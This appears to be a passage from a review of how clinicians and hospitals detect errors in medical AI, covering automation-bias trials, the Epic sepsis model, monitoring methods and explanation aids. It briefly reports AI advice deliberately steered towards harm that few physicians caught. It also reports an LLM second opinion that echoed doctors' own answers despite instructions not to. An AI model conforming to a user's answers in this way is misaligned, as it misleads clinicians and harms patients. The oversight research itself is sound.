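Cognitive forcing did not help with either problem. Three people in each group mentioned the decline unprompted. When asked, 8 of the 24 people in the forcing group reported it, compared with 10 of the 24 who saw the AI's answer first. In the last stage, the forcing group was right 52.08% of the time and the other group 64.58%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This is not enough to conclude that forcing did harm, since the two groups did not differ over the experiment as a whole and the gap in the last stage comes from ten recordings per person.

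Schlicker and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for this: people who kept disagreeing with a system they believed to be 96% accurate may have concluded that their own hearing was at fault. On five-point scales, participants' confidence in their own classifications fell from 3.39 to 3.04, and their trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03. In the forcing group, confidence in the first, unaided answer had already dropped by the third stage, whereas trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth.

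The experiment has limits. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, and only about one in ten participants worked in cardiology, although experience did not affect the results. Participants could not examine a patient or see vital signs. The order of the stages was fixed, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. It is also unclear whether the results of the last stage came from the AI's errors or from the mismatched sound and picture. Participants were not told the right answers, so they could judge the AI only by their own listening. On the other hand, a real fault would probably be subtler than this one, and a busy ward more distracting than a quiet room with good headphones.

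### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Most doctors in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) did not learn that the AI was wrong, even though they received immediate feedback on every patient's outcome.

In one experiment, 105 doctors decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. The doctors nevertheless treated 89% of the "high" patients and only 56% of the "low" ones. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the right answer for both groups was 50 (70 minus 20). They gave 69.5 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" ones.

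The second experiment, with 118 doctors, used a drug that had no effect. 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was now zero. The doctors gave 67.6 for the "high" group and 47.2 for the "low" group, which shows that they trusted the labels and thought the drug worked.

Chance can't explain the 18-point gap in the average rating, even though each doctor had limited evidence. In the first experiment a typical doctor treated about 17 "low" patients and saw about 12 recover, which is compatible with a wide range of true recovery rates. But chance would have misled doctors in both directions, and about as many would have seen the "low" patients do better as the "high" ones. Part of the gap probably came from the doctors' own decisions. Someone who follows a wrong label gathers less of the evidence that would refute it, and in both experiments the doctors who treated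 fewer "low" patients also rated the drug lower for that group.

This was not clearly irrational. The disease was invented, the doctors had no other information, and nobody had told them whether the AI was validated or experimental. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may have been sensible in those conditions, but argue that the recoveries should at least have changed the ratings. The doctors were also online volunteers who reported their own profession. The experiments had no group with labels from a human source, so they can't show whether it mattered that the labels came from an AI. The same team had earlier found much the same behaviour among the public.

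Deliberate tampering may be no easier to spot. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, in which the AI's advice on written neurocritical-care cases had been steered towards harmful choices. The preprint reports that 2 of 225 physicians detected the manipulation.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example from real hospitals is the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, hundreds of US hospitals were using it before anyone had evaluated it independently. The external validation, published in 2021, covered 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and positive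 predictive value 12%.

By those figures, about 66 in every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model would have flagged 22 of these patients and missed 44, while raising about 159 false alarms. About 5.4% of patients with no alert had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients, so a nurse could conclude almost nothing from the absence of an alert.

She would certainly have known that most alerts were false. She couldn't see that the system was also missing cases, because when a doctor recognised sepsis without an alert, it looked like ordinary good care. Only someone who compared all the sepsis diagnoses with all the alerts could find out that two-thirds of the diagnoses had come without an alert.

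The model probably performed poorly from the start rather than drifting. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* contrasts the 0.63 with the much better performance originally advertised, and uses the model as an example of software evaluated on one population and used on another. If so, a hospital that monitored only for changes in performance would have raised no alarm.

Epic later released a second version, but the validations described in section one show that it needs local checking too. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, treats the original episode as one of four documented cases of an "accountability vacuum", where it is unclear who is responsible for validating, monitoring and correcting a system, or nobody does so consistently.

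### How a hospital can find out

Several methods exist, and each needs both something in the software and something in the organisation.

| Method | Technical part | Organisational part |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running before launch | Software processes live cases and stores its outputs without displaying them | Someone sets the pass mark in advance and decides whether to launch |
| Logs of outputs and overrides | Record of each output, the model version and the clinician's response | Someone reads the log and investigates changes |
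| Comparison with confirmed diagnoses | Link between the log and later scans, laboratory results and discharge records | Clinicians agree on what counts as confirmation and settle disputed cases |
| Sampling | Selection of cases for review, including unflagged ones | A second reader with time to review them |
| Drift statistics | Automatic comparison of current inputs and outputs with earlier ones | An agreed alarm level and someone to respond |
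| Power to suspend | Off switch, and a way back to the previous version | A named person with written authority |

Silent running, in which a tool runs in the background without showing staff its alerts, is the easiest chance to avoid another failure like Epic's. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that it shows how accurate a model is locally, whether it does worse for some groups of patients, and how many alerts staff should expect. At NYU Langone Health in New York, the chief health informatics officer told TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support* that his team watches a new tool in the background for months, then shows its alerts to a small group of doctors before anyone else. Silent running also provides a baseline from before staff start acting on alerts, which changes the outcomes.

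Testing before launch can't show how clinicians will react to the outputs or what will happen once the system is in use. The first year may be the riskiest. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA, 60 of which had a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. That share may be inflated because newer devices have had less time to be recalled later.

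After launch, logging is the easiest step to automate. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a platform that records the inputs, output, time, model version and clinician's response for every case. Readers can mark an output as wrong, which opens a short questionnaire about the reason.

The heart-sound experiment illustrates what such a log could reveal. Participants contradicted the AI in 58% of cases in the last stage. Given their accuracy and the AI's, they could have contradicted it in at most 29% of cases in the first stage. The override rate therefore at least doubled, yet only 6 of the 48 participants remarked on any decline in the AI's performance. Anyone tallying their answers would have had good reason to investigate.

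A low override rate is hard to interpret. Poursoltan and colleagues note that when clinicians barely edit an AI's draft, the draft may be good or the clinicians may not be reading it closely. An override log also omits any miss that nobody spotted.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a sharper signal, in which clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the model's in every case and the hospital treats disagreement as a warning. Reviewers would also track how often clinician and model are both wrong. This kind of cognitive forcing did not improve the final answers in the heart-sound experiment, but it could have helped detect a fault in the AI. Participants' first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so a growing gap between those answers and the AI's would have suggested that the AI was the source of the problem. The proposal still needs to be tested in a working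 hospital, where hurried staff may not give an honest first answer.

When a clinician and the system disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. To find out, the hospital needs confirmed diagnoses, and even these require care. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI that extracted quality measures from patient records, in which nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and human reviewers turned out to be human errors. Diagnoses are also confirmed unevenly, because flagged patients usually get further tests, while others may go home. How to audit a model when true diagnoses arrive late or rarely is still an open research question, according to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews.

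Sampling fills part of the gap if the sample is large and includes unflagged cases. In the collapsed-lung example, the working tool misses 6 of 1,000 patients and the faulty one misses 16. A reviewer who rereads a random 10% of the unflagged scans will find no misses about half the time if the tool is working, and nearly one time in five if it is faulty. One round of review therefore proves little, and a small hospital might need to pool its results with others.

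*Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes that reviewers check cases with warning signs instead of a fixed share of all cases. Warning signs include an unsupported citation or an answer that changes when someone runs the model again. This should find more errors per hour of review. However, a targeted sample can't be used directly to estimate the overall error rate, and it misses errors that show no warning sign. A hospital probably needs to use both methods.

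Drift statistics don't require waiting for diagnoses because they measure changes in the input data. If patients are suddenly older, images are darker or a laboratory value is missing more often than before, the model may be working outside the conditions it was trained on. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* also lists changes in coding systems and disease prevalence as causes of drift.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may stay accurate overall while getting worse at one hospital, on one generation of equipment or for one group of patients. Suppose one chest X-ray in ten comes from a new machine, and the tool's sensitivity on those images drops from 94% to 60%. Its overall sensitivity falls only to 90.6%, which is unlikely to alarm anyone.

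The opposite mistake is to react to noise. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* mentions a COVID-19 model whose AUROC averaged about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks in use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74. A committee that saw only the worst period might have switched off a model that was only fluctuating. Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A monthly check with a 4% chance of a false alarm each time has a 39% chance of producing at least one in a year.

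Hospitals get little help in choosing the alarm level. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, found only one guideline on the subject, with limited advice on measures and statistical methods. Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία* describes AEGIS, a scheme proposed by researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institutet. It uses preset rules to decide whether each new version of a model is approved, conditionally approved, referred for clinical review or rejected. A separate alarm signals when the version already in use needs a closer look. As the article notes, a shift in the data does not by itself mean that the model is making mistakes, so a person still has to decide how to respond.

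That person needs the power to stop the system. The AI Act's duty to suspend use will apply to the hospital as a whole, but one person has to decide at short notice. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes reviewing AI failures in meetings like those at which doctors review deaths and complications. Each review would end with a corrective action, an accountable owner and a plan for follow-up. The body in charge would be independent of the people who develop the AI or deal with its vendor, which seems wise, since whoever championed a purchase may be slow to admit that it has failed.

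But naming one person is not enough. According to *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance* in Becker's Hospital Review, researchers found that a single individual decided whether to implement a model at some US academic centres, with no consistent requirement to evaluate it. Without an evaluation, that person could have full authority to suspend a failing system but no data showing that it was failing.

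### How often hospitals do this

The most complete figures come from the United States, where 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, according to the federal office for health technology policy (ASTP, 2025). Healthcare Dive reports that 82% of those hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy, 74% checked for bias and 79% did some evaluation or monitoring after launch.

*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports a much lower figure for monitoring after launch in the same year, 58.1%. The two figures are probably compatible. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey asks hospitals what proportion of their models they have evaluated, and researchers can choose to count only those that answered "most" or "all". If that accounts for the difference, about four in five hospitals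 monitor at least some of their models, and fewer than three in five monitor most of them.

The share of hospitals that evaluated accuracy for all or most models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that assessed bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. But *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that well-resourced health systems do these checks significantly more often than rural hospitals and those in deprived areas. So the hospitals most likely to differ from those where developers tested the software may be the least likely to check it.

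A survey reported in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) found that about a quarter of US hospitals used FDA-cleared imaging AI in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring.

These are all hospitals' self-reports, and none shows whether the monitoring would catch a fault. Three-quarters of hospitals also told ASTP that several entities shared responsibility for evaluating predictive AI. That could mean a well-run committee, or it could mean the situation Gaube and colleagues warned of, in which two overseers each leave the problem to the other.

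Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, cites a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the studies had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue overseeing the system. Yesil does not name the review, and the title goes well beyond the finding. Twelve studies is a small sample, and some hospitals may have had oversight that the studies did not report, such as a monthly audit left out of a paper on the model's performance.

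## Technical aids to checking and how well they work

Software can help clinicians check its output, for example by explaining it, displaying a confidence score or warning that an answer looks doubtful. A good aid raises d, the share of wrong outputs that clinicians override, without raising f, the share of right outputs that they override. An aid that only makes clinicians more suspicious will raise both.

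### What explanations consist of

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. SmoothGrad, one common method, calculates how strongly each pixel affects the output in many copies of the image, each with slight random noise added, and averages the results. If a detection aid reports a lung nodule but the colour lies over the shoulder, the radiologist has a reason to doubt the finding.

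A feature attribution does something similar for data in a patient's record, giving each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the score. Suppose the average risk of sepsis on a ward is 5% and the software gives one patient a risk of 30%. The attribution might assign 12 of the extra 25 percentage points to a high level of lactate in the blood, 8 to a fast heart rate and 5 to the patient's age. A nurse who knows that the laboratory has withdrawn the lactate result can discount the score.

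A language model can explain in writing how the symptoms lead to its diagnosis. This kind of explanation is the easiest to read, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, although their experiment is the best evidence in favour of written reasoning.

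### Showing an error or just persuading

An explanation reveals an error if it contains a claim that the clinician can check and find to be wrong. In an example from Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a language model's analysis of a case included a fever, and one of the doctors objected that the patient's temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F.

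An explanation merely persuades if it makes clinicians more likely to accept the output whether or not it is right. This lowers both d and f. If the software is accurate, it can still reduce total errors because clinicians reject fewer correct outputs, but it doesn't help them find the wrong ones.

A study that includes only correct outputs can't show whether an explanation helps clinicians check the output or persuades them to accept it, because the most persuasive explanation will get the best results. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports this limitation, since all the diagnostic advice in the study was correct.

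A better test is to scramble the explanation without telling the doctors. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers did this by shuffling the features and their contributions, so that the reasons given for an insulin dose made no sense. Doctors who accept the dose just as readily with scrambled reasons are not using the reasons to check it. The test covered only 10 cases, so it is more useful as a design for larger studies than as evidence.

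### Heat maps

The best-known test of whether heat maps expose errors is a 2023 trial by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In an online survey, 457 US hospital clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the AI's output with or without a heat map on the chest X-ray.

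Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. A normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. Heat maps therefore reduced the loss by only about 2 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. This was close to a best case for the method, because the biased models relied on features with little bearing on the diagnosis, which a heat map should reveal.

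A later study found little benefit from heat maps even with ordinary software. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, then with its prediction, and finally with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons had the most practice by the time they saw the heat map, so the order should have favoured it.

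The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. Some of those eight measured whether people understood, trusted or liked the explanations. One was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for trust. Such ratings are weak evidence about oversight, since a merely persuasive explanation would also earn trust.

Heat maps are also little help with errors of omission, because the software has no finding to explain on a scan it has not flagged.

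### Written reasoning from a language model

Spitzer and colleagues tested written explanations on 101 US radiologists. All of them diagnosed the same 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed their answers as free text. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, and did not correct the model's mistakes.

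Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains from a diagnosis alone (5.0 points) and from a ranked list of five possible diagnoses (2.5 points) were not significant. The table shows how often the radiologists' answers matched the model's. Where it gives a range, one end is the result for cases with a correct explanation and the other is for cases with an incorrect one.

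| What the radiologist saw | Model's own accuracy | Followed when wrong | Followed when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 91–94% |

In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists rejected about 70% of the model's wrong diagnoses when they saw its reasoning and 69% to 75% when they did not, so d hardly changed. The improvement was in f, since they overrode 6% to 9% of the right diagnoses with the reasoning and 10% to 19% without it. They also had better advice to start with, because the model was right more often when it set out its reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct the model's errors, but these figures support a different account.

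The radiologists also did not seem to be checking the reasoning closely. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% if it was wrong, though careful readers should have been more suspicious of the flawed reasoning.

Radiologists again found it easier to reject a wrong diagnosis than to find the right one. In the step-by-step group, the model was right in 16 of the 20 cases, and the radiologists kept at least 14.5 of those answers on average. Spitzer and colleagues report that the model alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so this group's average score was below 16. On average, the radiologists rejected nearly three of the model's four errors, but they must therefore have found the right diagnosis for fewer than 1.5 of them.

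Radiologists were worst at spotting the model's errors when it listed five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so radiologists stop considering other diagnoses. This is plausible, but the model was also wrong on more cases in this format, and some of those cases might have misled radiologists in any format. The experiment had few wrong outputs overall, and the 30% figure for step-by-step reasoning comes from 23 radiologists and four cases.

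The layout of an explanation may matter less than its content. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung conditions with an AI that presented its explanations as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The study also varied how often the AI's suggestions were wrong. Each doctor diagnosed five patients under each of the eight combinations of format and error rate.

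In a study by Chu and colleagues, the format of the explanation made no significant difference to doctors' accuracy, but it did affect their trust. Accuracy was 96.4% with highlighted text and 96.8% with tables, while trust on a five-point scale was 4.17 for the text and 3.02 for the tables. However, the doctors chose from only three possible answers and made about 31 errors in 880 diagnoses, which is too few to detect a modest difference in accuracy between formats. The study also had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show whether explanations helped.

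Doctors took an average of 102 seconds per case when the AI made more mistakes and 88 seconds when it made fewer, which suggests that they noticed when the AI was less reliable and checked more carefully. With decision trees, the difference was 28 seconds. A format that saves time when the AI is right may lose that advantage when the AI is often wrong.

### Confidence scores and calibration

A confidence score is meant to direct the clinician's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. It can do this only if it is calibrated, meaning that outputs with a given confidence are correct at that rate. For example, about 80 of every 100 outputs marked "80%" should be correct.

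Calibrated software still produces some wrong outputs with high confidence. A fold of skin on a chest X-ray can look like the edge of a collapsed lung, and the software might flag it as one with 95% confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated tool is wrong in 5 of every 100 outputs at that confidence level. The table shows 1,000 outputs from an imaginary, perfectly calibrated tool.

| Displayed confidence | Outputs | Right | Wrong |
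|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| 55% | 100 | 55 | 45 |

A radiologist who examines only the 100 doubtful outputs will find errors in almost half of them, which is a good use of her time. But she will miss the other 45 errors, at least half of the total, because they are among the outputs that the display encouraged her to accept.

Calibration may also fail when software moves to a hospital where the condition is rarer, since a smaller share of its flags will be right. Even a calibrated score is useful only if it separates likely errors from unlikely ones. In the example from section one, a tool that displayed "54%" beside every flag would be calibrated, but the score would not help anyone decide which flags to examine.

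Clinicians also have to act on the score, and in Wang and colleagues' knee-scan study, the AI still misled them when scores were low.

### Who answers first

A clinician who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it, adjusting too little from that starting point. Asking her to answer first is meant to prevent this. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders in a randomised trial of 70 US doctors, almost all specialists in internal medicine. The doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour, using a version of GPT-4 that had been given special instructions.

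In one group, the model gave its diagnoses and suggested next steps before the doctor answered. In the other, the doctor answered first using ordinary reference works, then pasted the case and her answers into the system and could revise her answers. The system also summarised where she and the model agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of each diagnosis. This should raise d by making the doctor confront a specific disagreement instead of a finished answer.

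Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources alone, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. Doctors did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, when the AI went first. Cognitive forcing, which is similar to having the AI go second, did not improve the final answers in the heart-sound experiment either.

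Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after doctors saw the AI's second opinion, but fell in 12.

The trial also revealed that the supposedly independent second opinion could be influenced by the doctor's answers. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group. The model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had answered first, compared with 3% when the model had answered first, despite instructions to disregard the doctor's answers. The model may therefore appear to confirm a doctor's mistake. Developers could avoid this by having the software send the model only the case at first, then add the doctor's answers after the model has given its own diagnoses.

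Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over ordinary resources to the way they adapted the model for collaboration. They point to the 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, in which an unmodified model gave no significant benefit on the same cases. The comparison is suggestive, but no group in the new trial used an unmodified model. Also, 32% of doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors and do not report d or f. Doctors who used the model did not do significantly better than the model alone, which had the highest average score.

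### A warning about the particular answer

Qazi and colleagues' second trial tested whether a behavioural nudge, a cue that steers people without restricting their choices, can reduce automation bias. They gave 72 doctors six written cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations that the doctors could choose to consult. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Unlike in the first trial, both groups received the errors.

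Doctors in the treatment group received two cues. The first was general and gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The second was specific to each case. Three language models from different families rated the recommendation's accuracy, and the doctor saw the average as a number and a coloured traffic light. The control group saw only the recommendations.

The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. That would be a large effect, especially since the doctors had already had at least 10 hours of instruction in using a language model, which Qazi and colleagues required.

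The published summary gives one score for all six cases, so it doesn't show whether doctors also rejected more of the sound recommendations. This matters because half of the recommendations were wrong. Suppose a warning raises d from 40% to 60% but also f from 3% to 6%. With a yes-or-no output, the errors remaining in 1,000 cases would be as follows.

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
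| Software wrong in 50% of cases | 315 | 230 |
| Software wrong in 10% of cases | 87 | 94 |

The same warning would look very successful in a trial but slightly increase errors in a hospital. The traffic light may avoid this problem, because a green light on sound advice could lower f. To show whether it does, the trial would need to report results separately for right and wrong recommendations.

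It is also unclear which cue helped, because the treatment group received both. The traffic light may work better on planted errors than on real ones, since models trained on similar material might easily detect an error inserted by a researcher but make the same errors as ChatGPT. Qazi and colleagues posted the trial as a preprint in June 2026, and it still needs peer review.

### Software that checks or corrects other software

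The traffic light is a simple automated second check, in which one model rates another's answer and a person decides what to do. A more ambitious version sends a correction directly back to the first model. This is appealing because so much harmful advice can get past clinicians. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a deployment in African primary care in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical record.

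Chen and colleagues replayed 300 cases to seven AI systems step by step, revealing test results in the order they had become available. Most were cardiology admissions in China and the United States, and the rest were teaching cases. At each step the system had to recommend tests and treatment and decide whether the patient should stay in hospital. Physicians and other annotators with clinical backgrounds then rated a sample of these decisions. Of the Chinese cases in which the system reached an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one earlier decision with moderate or severe potential for harm. A second check that looked only at the final diagnosis would have passed all of these cases. The most common failure was missing an urgent action.

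For 150 cases, the researchers returned to the system's first error and continued from there with different kinds of feedback. Language models drafted the corrections, and no clinician saw them before the system received them.

| Result | After "rejected, reconsider" | After a correction with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Original error resolved at the next step | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| New, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem within two steps | 19.7% | 30.2% |

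Specific corrections worked far better than a bare rejection, whether written under headings or in ordinary prose. But they led to more new problems, and only 39.6% of corrected cases ended with the error resolved, a defensible decision and no new danger. The annotators found few faults in the corrections themselves. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept following corrections that newer test results had made out of date.

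If a system will go on advising about the same patient, an override button that only rejects its answer will probably leave the mistake in place. The clinician should be able to enter what was wrong and what to do instead, and someone should review that instruction when new results arrive. The experiment supports this only indirectly, since the corrections did not come from clinicians at work.

The study also tested how well a language model can judge safety. The model rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinical reviewers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.21, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Readers can use these three figures to estimate how many times the model and the reviewers would agree and disagree in 1,000 decisions.

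| | Reviewers: unsafe | Reviewers: not unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging model: unsafe | 170 | 330 | 500 |
| Judging model: not unsafe | 65 | 435 | 500 |
| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

Used as an alarm, this model would interrupt clinicians at half of their decisions. About a third of its alarms would be correct, and it would still miss more than a quarter of the unsafe decisions. It had the advantage of knowing the patient's final diagnosis, which no live checker would know. However, it was fairly small, and a stronger model might do better. The standard is also uncertain, because ten annotators who rated the same 50 errors in a pilot agreed only slightly on which ones could cause significant harm.

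### Which aids have the best evidence

The table ranks the aids by how strong the evidence is that they help clinicians reject wrong outputs without rejecting more correct ones. None of the trials establishes that an aid does both. Heat maps rank below aids that have been tested less thoroughly because tests of heat maps mostly found little benefit.

| Rank | Aid | Conditions of the main test | Result |
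|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy cue and traffic light | Qazi and colleagues: 72 trained doctors, written cases, planted errors in half | Higher overall score; effect on f unknown |
| 2 | Step-by-step reasoning | Spitzer and colleagues: 101 radiologists, 20 published cases, the model's own errors | Higher accuracy, mainly from a lower f and better advice |
| 3 | Answering before or after the AI, with a joint summary | Everett and colleagues: 70 doctors, up to six written cases, no planted errors | Both orders beat ordinary resources; little difference between them |
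| 4 | Heat maps | Jabbour and colleagues: 457 clinicians, online cases, deliberately biased models | No significant protection against wrong outputs |
| 5 | Confidence score alone | Wang and colleagues: 40 clinicians, 200 knee scans, no comparison without the score | Low scores did not prevent misleading outputs |
| 6 | Automated correction | Chen and colleagues: 150 errors in replayed cases, no clinician involved | Most errors resolved, but more new problems |

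The first two places could reasonably be reversed. Spitzer and colleagues had more participants and used the model's real mistakes, which makes their result easier to apply to a hospital. Qazi and colleagues rank first because their trial directly targeted wrong advice, and because the gain in Spitzer's experiment did not come from catching more wrong advice.

These aids also take time to use, and the trials mostly gave participants that time. Spitzer's radiologists had no upper time limit, and Everett's doctors spent more than ten minutes on each case. The step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, which take most of a minute to read. A radiologist with ninety seconds per scan would have to spend about half that time reading the explanation.

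## Working conditions, training and staffing for checking

Clinicians can only use an on-screen warning or explanation if they have time to read it. Only the hospital can provide that time, along with training, a sensible division of work between readers, practice without the software and permission to disagree with it. The evidence for these measures is uneven. Breast screening has a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, but the evidence for protecting staff who overrule software comes mostly from experiments outside medicine.

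### How much time is left for each case

Hospitals often buy AI to get through more cases. Suppose a radiologist has four hours to read 80 chest X-rays, or three minutes each. She spends two minutes looking at the image and one minute on the report. The hospital then buys software that flags suspected collapsed lungs and also drafts the report, which halves her reporting time. As in section one, it flags 17.5% of scans. Checking a flag and recording whether she agrees takes an extra minute and a half, which adds an average of about 16 seconds per scan.

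| Scans in four hours | Total time per scan | Reporting and checking flags | Left for looking at the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, without the software | 3 min | 1 min | 2 min |
| 80, with the software | 3 min | 46 s | 2 min 14 s |
| 100, with the software | 2 min 24 s | 46 s | 1 min 38 s |
| 120, with the software | 2 min | 46 s | 1 min 14 s |

With the old workload, the software gives her 14 more seconds per image. That gain disappears if her list grows to about 87 scans. If management raises the target by 25%, she has 18% less time to look at each image than she had before the hospital bought the software. The unflagged scans will probably lose the most time, because flags draw her attention to the other scans.

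Reading faster seems to cause more misses. In a 2015 experiment by Sokolovskaya and colleagues, five radiologists read CT scans at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at the faster speed. The study was small, and the radiologists worked without AI.

Time pressure may also make people rely more on the software. The EDPS cites a 2017 aviation paper arguing that time pressure can worsen automation bias, and the FDA applies the same reasoning to time-critical software. A direct test would give clinicians the same wrong outputs under different time limits and compare how many they catch. Without such a test for a given kind of software, a hospital that sets a reading target is largely guessing how much checking its clinicians will do.

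### Alerts and overrides

The sepsis validation found about 24 false alerts for each true one. If a nurse spent five minutes on every alert, that would mean about two hours of checking per real case. The hospital can staff that work, raise the alert threshold and miss more patients, or accept that nurses will dismiss many alerts unread.

In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts from older, rule-based software. These rates don't show whether the clinicians were right to override the alerts, though people often cite such figures as proof of alert fatigue. If only 4% of alerts are correct, a nurse who overrides 96% of them could be right every time, or she could be dismissing the correct alerts and acting on false ones. To find out, someone has to sample the dismissed alerts and look up what happened to the patients.

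### What training should contain

The EDPS wants training to include examples of the system's failures, because direct exposure to them can reduce automation bias. However, the study it cites for this is about process control, the supervision of industrial plants.

The medical evidence is weaker. In both Wang's knee study and Qazi's first trial, wrong outputs still misled clinicians who had received some preparation, but neither study had an untrained comparison group.

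The EDPS advises teaching operators how to explain a rejection if the system prompts them for a reason, and giving them criteria for a good decision where a task has no clear right answer. It also advises adapting training to how much people already know. For the collapsed-lung tool, a new trainee might need to see what a small collapse looks like, whereas a consultant might only need to know that the software tends to miss it.

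Training staff on cases where the software is wrong could also lead them to reject good outputs. If half of the practice cases contain an error, staff may expect errors half the time. Trainers should therefore include plenty of correct outputs and tell staff how often the software is wrong in their own hospital.

A useful trial would randomly assign clinicians to training with or without examples of AI failures, then report the share of wrong outputs they override (d) and the share of right outputs they override (f). It would need to repeat the test some months later, since any increase in vigilance after training may not last.

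### One reader or two

Hospitals can also change how many people check each case. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, which is called double reading, and difficult cases go to a consensus meeting. Double reading is expensive because most images are normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme, reports that a radiologist may read hundreds of images a week and that screening programmes are short of radiologists.

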